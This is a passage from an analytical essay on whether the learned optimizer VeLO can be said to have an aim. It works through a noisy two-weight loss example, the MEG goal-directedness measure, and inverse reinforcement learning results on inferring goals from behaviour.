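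The two-weight loss ½(x² + 0.1y²) can serve as an example if we add noise. x starts at 1 and y at 6. At each step, the gradient for x is x − b, where b is randomly 1 or −1. The user announces a run of 20 steps. The rule begins with long steps (α = 1) and may switch once to short ones (α = 0.2). Long steps shrink y by 10% each but keep x jumping between 1 and −1. Short steps reduce the jumping but shrink y by only 2%. Each aim predicts a different time for the switch:

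| Aim | Switch after step | Expected loss after step 4 | Average expected loss | Expected loss after step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss now | 3 | 1.259 | 0.918 | 0.537 |
| Lower the average loss | 9 | 1.275 | 0.738 | 0.232 |
| Lower the final loss | 14 | 1.275 | 0.792 | 0.160 |

The three aims also predict different effects of changing the announced length. If the announced length is 40 steps, the switch should still come after step 3 if the aim is a low loss now, but it should move to step 12 if the aim is a low average loss and to step 27 if the aim is a low final loss.

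A plain schedule can predict nearly the same behaviour as an aim. The schedule "take long steps for 70% of the announced run, then short ones" predicts a switch after step 14 of 20 and step 28 of 40, almost exactly where the final-loss aim predicts it. Without noise, the predictions differ. Long steps are then better throughout, so all three aims predict no switch, while the schedule still predicts one after step 14 of 20.

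VeLO's late drop in loss is consistent with both the final-loss aim and a schedule. A similar test for VeLO would vary the batch size, and therefore the noise, while keeping the training length it is given the same. If VeLO shortened its steps later or less when there was less noise, a schedule based only on training progress could not explain this. But the result would not show that VeLO has the aim, because a more complex formula that accounts for noise could produce the same behaviour.

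### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues quantified Dennett's idea with a measure they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

A system may pursue something imperfectly, so the measure allows for different levels of skill. For a single decision, the predicted probability of option d is

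π_β(d) = exp(β · u(d)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′))

where u(d) is the expected utility of d, and the sum in the denominator runs over all options d′. With β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. If there are n options and the system actually chooses according to π, then

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

With several decisions, the measure adds these terms up, and the predictions take later decisions into account.

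In one of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG with respect to cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

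We can rank the three aims from the noisy example by supposing that the rule must choose one of the three switching points in the table and always chooses step 14. MEG is log 3 = 1.10, its maximum, when the utility is the negative of the final loss. It is just over 0.05 for the average loss, by which step 14 is second best. It is 0.41 for the loss after step 4, even though step 14 is one of the two worst options by that measure.

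This happens because MEG also allows negative values of β, so doing consistently badly at an aim scores as high as doing consistently well. If the rule always switched after step 3, all three aims would get 1.10, since this is the best choice for the loss now and the worst for the other two. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version in which systems that do worse than random get negative scores. Ranking an optimizer's possible aims requires this version, because the best choice for one aim can be the worst for another.

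Multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change MEG, which is useful for studying VeLO because inner losses have very different scales. MEG is also zero for anything the system cannot affect, so a frozen VeLO cannot be goal-directed towards its average score over practice runs that are already finished.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, MEG is at least as high for the nearer outcome, provided that one considers every utility function over each. VeLO's updates affect the score of a practice run only through its final loss, and they affect the final loss only through the final weights. MEG therefore can't be higher for the score than for the loss, or higher for the loss than for the weights, so a high MEG doesn't show which outcome in such a chain is the real target.

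Every system that acts without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so someone has to decide which variables to consider. In a grid of 40 squares, MacDermott and colleagues found that narrow goals can also explain a policy better than the intended goal does. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. But when the program could search for a utility function that fit the policy, MEG stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares.

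All of their tests used this small grid, and they warn that the computation may be impractical for larger problems. VeLO changes millions of weights at each step, so one would have to study something simpler, such as the choice between a few step sizes. One would also have to do many runs with other choices, because watching VeLO alone does not provide predictions to compare its behaviour with.

### Wrong aim or poor skill?

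Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's aim from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many reward functions typically make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among reward functions that fit equally well, they suggested picking one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also favoured rewards that are zero in most situations.

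The problem gets worse if the agent may also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

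On the loss φ², for example, gradient descent with α = 1.1 raises the loss at every step. The rule may be pursuing a low loss with steps that are too long, or it may be pursuing a high loss successfully. A test on the flatter loss 0.1φ² seems to help, since the weight now shrinks by 22% per step and the loss falls. But that only moves the mistake to the other task:

| Aim | Skill needed to explain the updates |
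|---|---|
| A low loss | Poor on steep losses, where the steps are too long |
| A high loss | Poor on flat losses, where the steps lower the loss |
| Updates of exactly 1.1 times the gradient | Perfect |
| None | None, since the rule applies its formula whatever the result |

All four explanations predict the same updates on every task, so we can't choose between them by making more observations. Having VeLO's code and all its meta-parameters doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of the behaviour.

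They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The explanations in the last two rows of the table do little more than restate the behaviour, and such restatements are among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. Reversing both the aim and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description. If p is a procedure for pursuing any goal, one can define a second procedure that does for each goal what p does for its opposite. Given the opposite of the original goal, the second procedure produces the same behaviour as p did with the original.

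Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's aims takes further assumptions about the agent, which observation alone can't justify. A natural assumption for VeLO is that it is competent on tasks like its practice tasks. This rules out a high loss as its aim and suggests that its failures on very long runs come from poor skill. But it doesn't distinguish aiming at a low final loss from aiming at a proxy that accompanied low loss on the practice tasks. A stronger assumption is that VeLO aims at whatever it was selected for. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar assumption about people because human goals are not the goals of evolution, and for VeLO it would assume the answer to the question being asked.

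Cao, Cohen and Szpruch get further by assuming that an agent plans in a particular way and chooses partly at random, in a known way. They show that one can then recover its reward function from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two discount factors. In the noisy example, changing the announced length from 20 to 40 steps similarly helps to separate the aims, provided that the rule plans well.

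Another approach is to measure an agent's skill separately from its aim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to estimate what an agent can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it is capable of. This makes VeLO's late drop in loss more informative. The shorter runs showed that VeLO could have reached a low loss sooner, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the higher loss at the same step of a longer run.

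An optimizer's inner workings could also provide evidence of its objective, but simply searching the weights for a goal probably won't. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to recognize the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that weights do not directly encode goals, though they acknowledge that the problem may be the classifiers. Two artificial tasks are also too few to support a conclusion about networks in general.

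### Is there a fact about which aim it has?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. In their view, a measure such as MEG measures how well a model of an agent fits a system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. One could similarly ask whether VeLO's aim is a low final loss on any task or only on tasks with reliable gradients. Each added condition gives a slightly different aim, and most runs are consistent with all of these aims.

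A study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues found that the animals' brains track progress through a task. The mice apparently don't need to represent the goal to reach it. VeLO's clock and loss features could likewise guide it to a low final loss without any representation of that loss. In that case, the final loss might be the aim that best predicts the updates, even though progress readings would do more to produce them.

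*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which one a system has. It mentions "reduce training loss" as an obvious candidate for a language model's goal, but compares this to saying that animals aim to maximize their genetic fitness, which they don't particularly think about. For VeLO, the closest counterpart to fitness is the meta-loss, which it never receives, rather than the inner loss.

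*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the more realist view that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. For VeLO, this argument would require cases where the final-loss aim predicts updates that a schedule or another simple formula does not, and the late drop in loss is not one of them.

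Which aim best predicts VeLO's step sizes is a matter of fact once researchers specify the tasks, the candidate aims and the level of skill, even if it is unsettled whether update rules have aims. In the noisy example, a rule that switches after step 14 does not fit the aim of lowering the loss now.
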